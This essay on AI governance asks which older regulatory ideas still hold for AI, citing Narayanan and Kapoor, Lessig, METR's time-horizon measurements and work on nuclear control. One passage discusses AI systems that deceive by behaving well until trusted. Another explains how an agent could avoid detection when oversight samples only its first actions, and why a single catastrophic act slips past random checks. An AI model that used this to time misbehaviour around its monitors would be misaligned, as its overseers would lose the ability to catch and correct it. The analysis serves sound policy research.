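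Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, which removes much of the reassurance about misuse that the history of electricity can give. They rely instead on better defences. When worms spread across the internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, the response that worked was improved software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restrictions on who could own a computer.

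By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). In September, Narayanan wrote that human control could break down if this process ran without people, and that regulators should concentrate on it. The two sides now disagree more about how likely such a discontinuity is than about what would make the older patterns fail.

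A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, takes their argument to imply that anything people do today to prepare for superintelligence will be mistargeted. If so, first-principles research has the same problem, since it also has to guess what the machines will be like. The best reply is Dafoe's scenario, in which people who wait for the details might have only months left to act.

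### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar dispute about the internet. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference that "cyberlaw" made about as much sense as a "law of the horse". Many court cases involve horse sales, horse races or people kicked by horses, but he argued that students would understand these cases better by studying contracts, property and negligence than by collecting horse cases. He also warned that judges and professors who understood little about computers would probably write bad special rules for them.

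Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that people could learn something from studying the internet. A shop assistant can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website couldn't, so the same ban on selling pornography to children worked much less well online. Programmers could change that by adding age checks. Lessig concluded that software design constrains people, as law, social norms and prices do, and that governments can regulate behaviour by regulating that design.

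A follower of Easterbrook could answer that this is a general theory that applies equally to a speed bump. It does, but lawyers had paid little attention to design until the internet made it hard to ignore. Lessig's example supports having a specialised field for AI. It gives less support to starting from first principles, because Lessig noticed what was new by asking why an existing law worked in a shop and not on a website.

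### The four conditions, one at a time

For each way in which AI is supposed to be different, some older results fail and others survive:

| What may be new about AI | Older result that assumes the opposite | Older result that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard acts strategically | A component's failure rate in tests predicts its failure rate in use | Programs should have only the access that their task requires |
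| There is little chance to learn from accidents | Trial and error makes societies safer than foresight does | Organisations can learn from near misses and simulations |
| AI changes faster than regulators can act | Governments do best by taking small steps and correcting them | Early decisions should be easy to reverse |
| Private firms are ahead of states | Inspectors can account for dangerous material that states control | Regulators can make firms plan for their own risks |

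Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption doesn't show how ordinary use would expose a system that behaves well until it has power. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, and its owner shuts it down long before anyone gives it an important job. A deceptive system would pass every trial of this kind, just as a model can behave well on a test it recognises. They call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. They may be right, but then new research would have solved the problem, rather than the usual pattern of adoption.

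The rule of minimum access, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out for computer security in 1975, limits the damage a program can do whether it is faulty, hijacked or scheming, unless it can break through the limits. Random inspection, which arms control theorists studied in the 1960s, also allows for an opponent who plans. If reviewers can check 50 of an AI agent's 1,000 actions and always check the first 50, the agent can wait until later to misbehave. If they choose at random, they have about a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one of 20 harmful actions, but only a 5 per cent chance of catching a harmful action if there is just one. Random checks therefore work much better against repeated misbehaviour than against one catastrophic act.

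**Accidents.** In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and recovering, because nobody can foresee most dangers. This works only if the mistakes are survivable. In 1991, however, James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz described how organisations learn from events that are rare or have never happened. Airlines, for instance, study near-collisions much as they study collisions. AI produces many small failures to study, but people may not recognise the near misses among them, as Maas feared. This premise is therefore partly true.

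METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On mostly software tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

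Illinois passed its audit law 18 months before the first audits are due. If the trend continues, the horizon will double five times in that period, making it 32 times as long. A list of approved safeguards from 2026 would be badly out of date by then, but a duty to match safeguards to a model's abilities would still make sense.

The pace of progress seems to be measured fairly well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace that is only about four months of progress.

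Whether the measure applies to ordinary work is less certain. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with OpenAI's and Google's own data on tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's pace, gaps of that size amount to a lag of about a year and a half, though Naam finds the gap growing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff, for example, found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

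That should do little to reassure a regulator worried about cyberattacks, because the result of a break-in can also be checked. The premise about speed therefore holds for AI development and at least some kinds of misuse, though the economic effects may still take decades.

Charles Lindblom's 1959 advice that governments take small steps and correct their mistakes works badly if the technology changes several times between steps. David Collingridge's 1980 advice to make decisions that are easy to reverse then becomes more important. He observed that a new technology is easy to change while its effects are still unknown, and hard to change once they are clear. For example, a company that delays publishing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, can publish them later, but it can't recall them once others have copies.

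**Private firms.** Governments controlled nuclear weapons technology from early on, whereas companies lead in AI and control much of the evidence about it. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

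AI companies know more about their systems than regulators do, but this is a reason to read regulatory studies. Firms that know more than their regulator are one of that field's main subjects, and management-based regulation was designed for them. The knowledge gap weakens the case only for older work that assumes the state is in charge.

### How borrowing can mislead

Researchers who do use older work can choose the wrong part of it. In the 43 works that Hatz reviewed, a popular template for governing AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Software is much harder to track than uranium, so some researchers propose tracking advanced chips instead. Chips are physical objects that few companies make, but they don't give off radiation that would help inspectors find them. Controlling chips also achieves little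 once someone has released a trained model, which anyone can copy.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build bombs, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power, partly because a country that built a reactor carelessly suffered most of the consequences itself. The comparison fails for an AI system that can spread across borders, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

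Complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts interact, can mislead in another way. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen 2025) borrows an argument from pandemic policy that waiting for better evidence can be far worse than acting early. Suppose a harm starts at $1 million and doubles every week, while precautions cost $1 million a week. After ten weeks, the harm has passed $1 billion and the precautions have cost $10 million. If the harm instead grows by $1 million a week, it reaches only $11 million, and waiting for evidence looks much more reasonable.

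So the borrowed conclusion depends on how the harm spreads. The harm from a computer worm may double repeatedly, but the harm from a biased hiring tool sold to one employer after another probably doesn't. Kolt and colleagues recognise this and tell regulators to look at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems. However, they assume that the cost of early action often grows only steadily. Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, expect restrictions on powerful models to become increasingly demanding as such models get cheaper to train.

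Kolt and colleagues also criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable" effects, a test borrowed from negligence and product-safety law. The test suits a simple product better than a network of AI systems whose failures set off other failures. Perrow's work on normal accidents had already shown why, so lawmakers could have learned from one older literature about the limits of another.

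These are reasons to reject particular answers, but researchers have to know an answer and the conditions behind it before they can tell that it fails. A failed answer can also be useful. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. Hatz cites this as a warning against AI treaties that lock in one country's lead. Hatz also cites Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies got past even wartime security. Ord concluded that an AI developer shouldn't rely on secrecy to preserve its lead and postpone safety research until just before a breakthrough.

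Even votes for digital minds have a precedent of sorts. English landowners used to divide their property among dependants so that each part carried a vote, and in 1696 Parliament declared transfers made for that purpose void. The practice continued into the nineteenth century, partly because it was hard to prove why someone had transferred land. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a rule that would avoid this problem by making a mind that copies itself share its existing vote with the copy. They seem to have worked this out from first principles, and their rule is better than Parliament's. But the older case gives a reason to prefer it to a ban on copying for political purposes, since such a ban would also require proof of motive.
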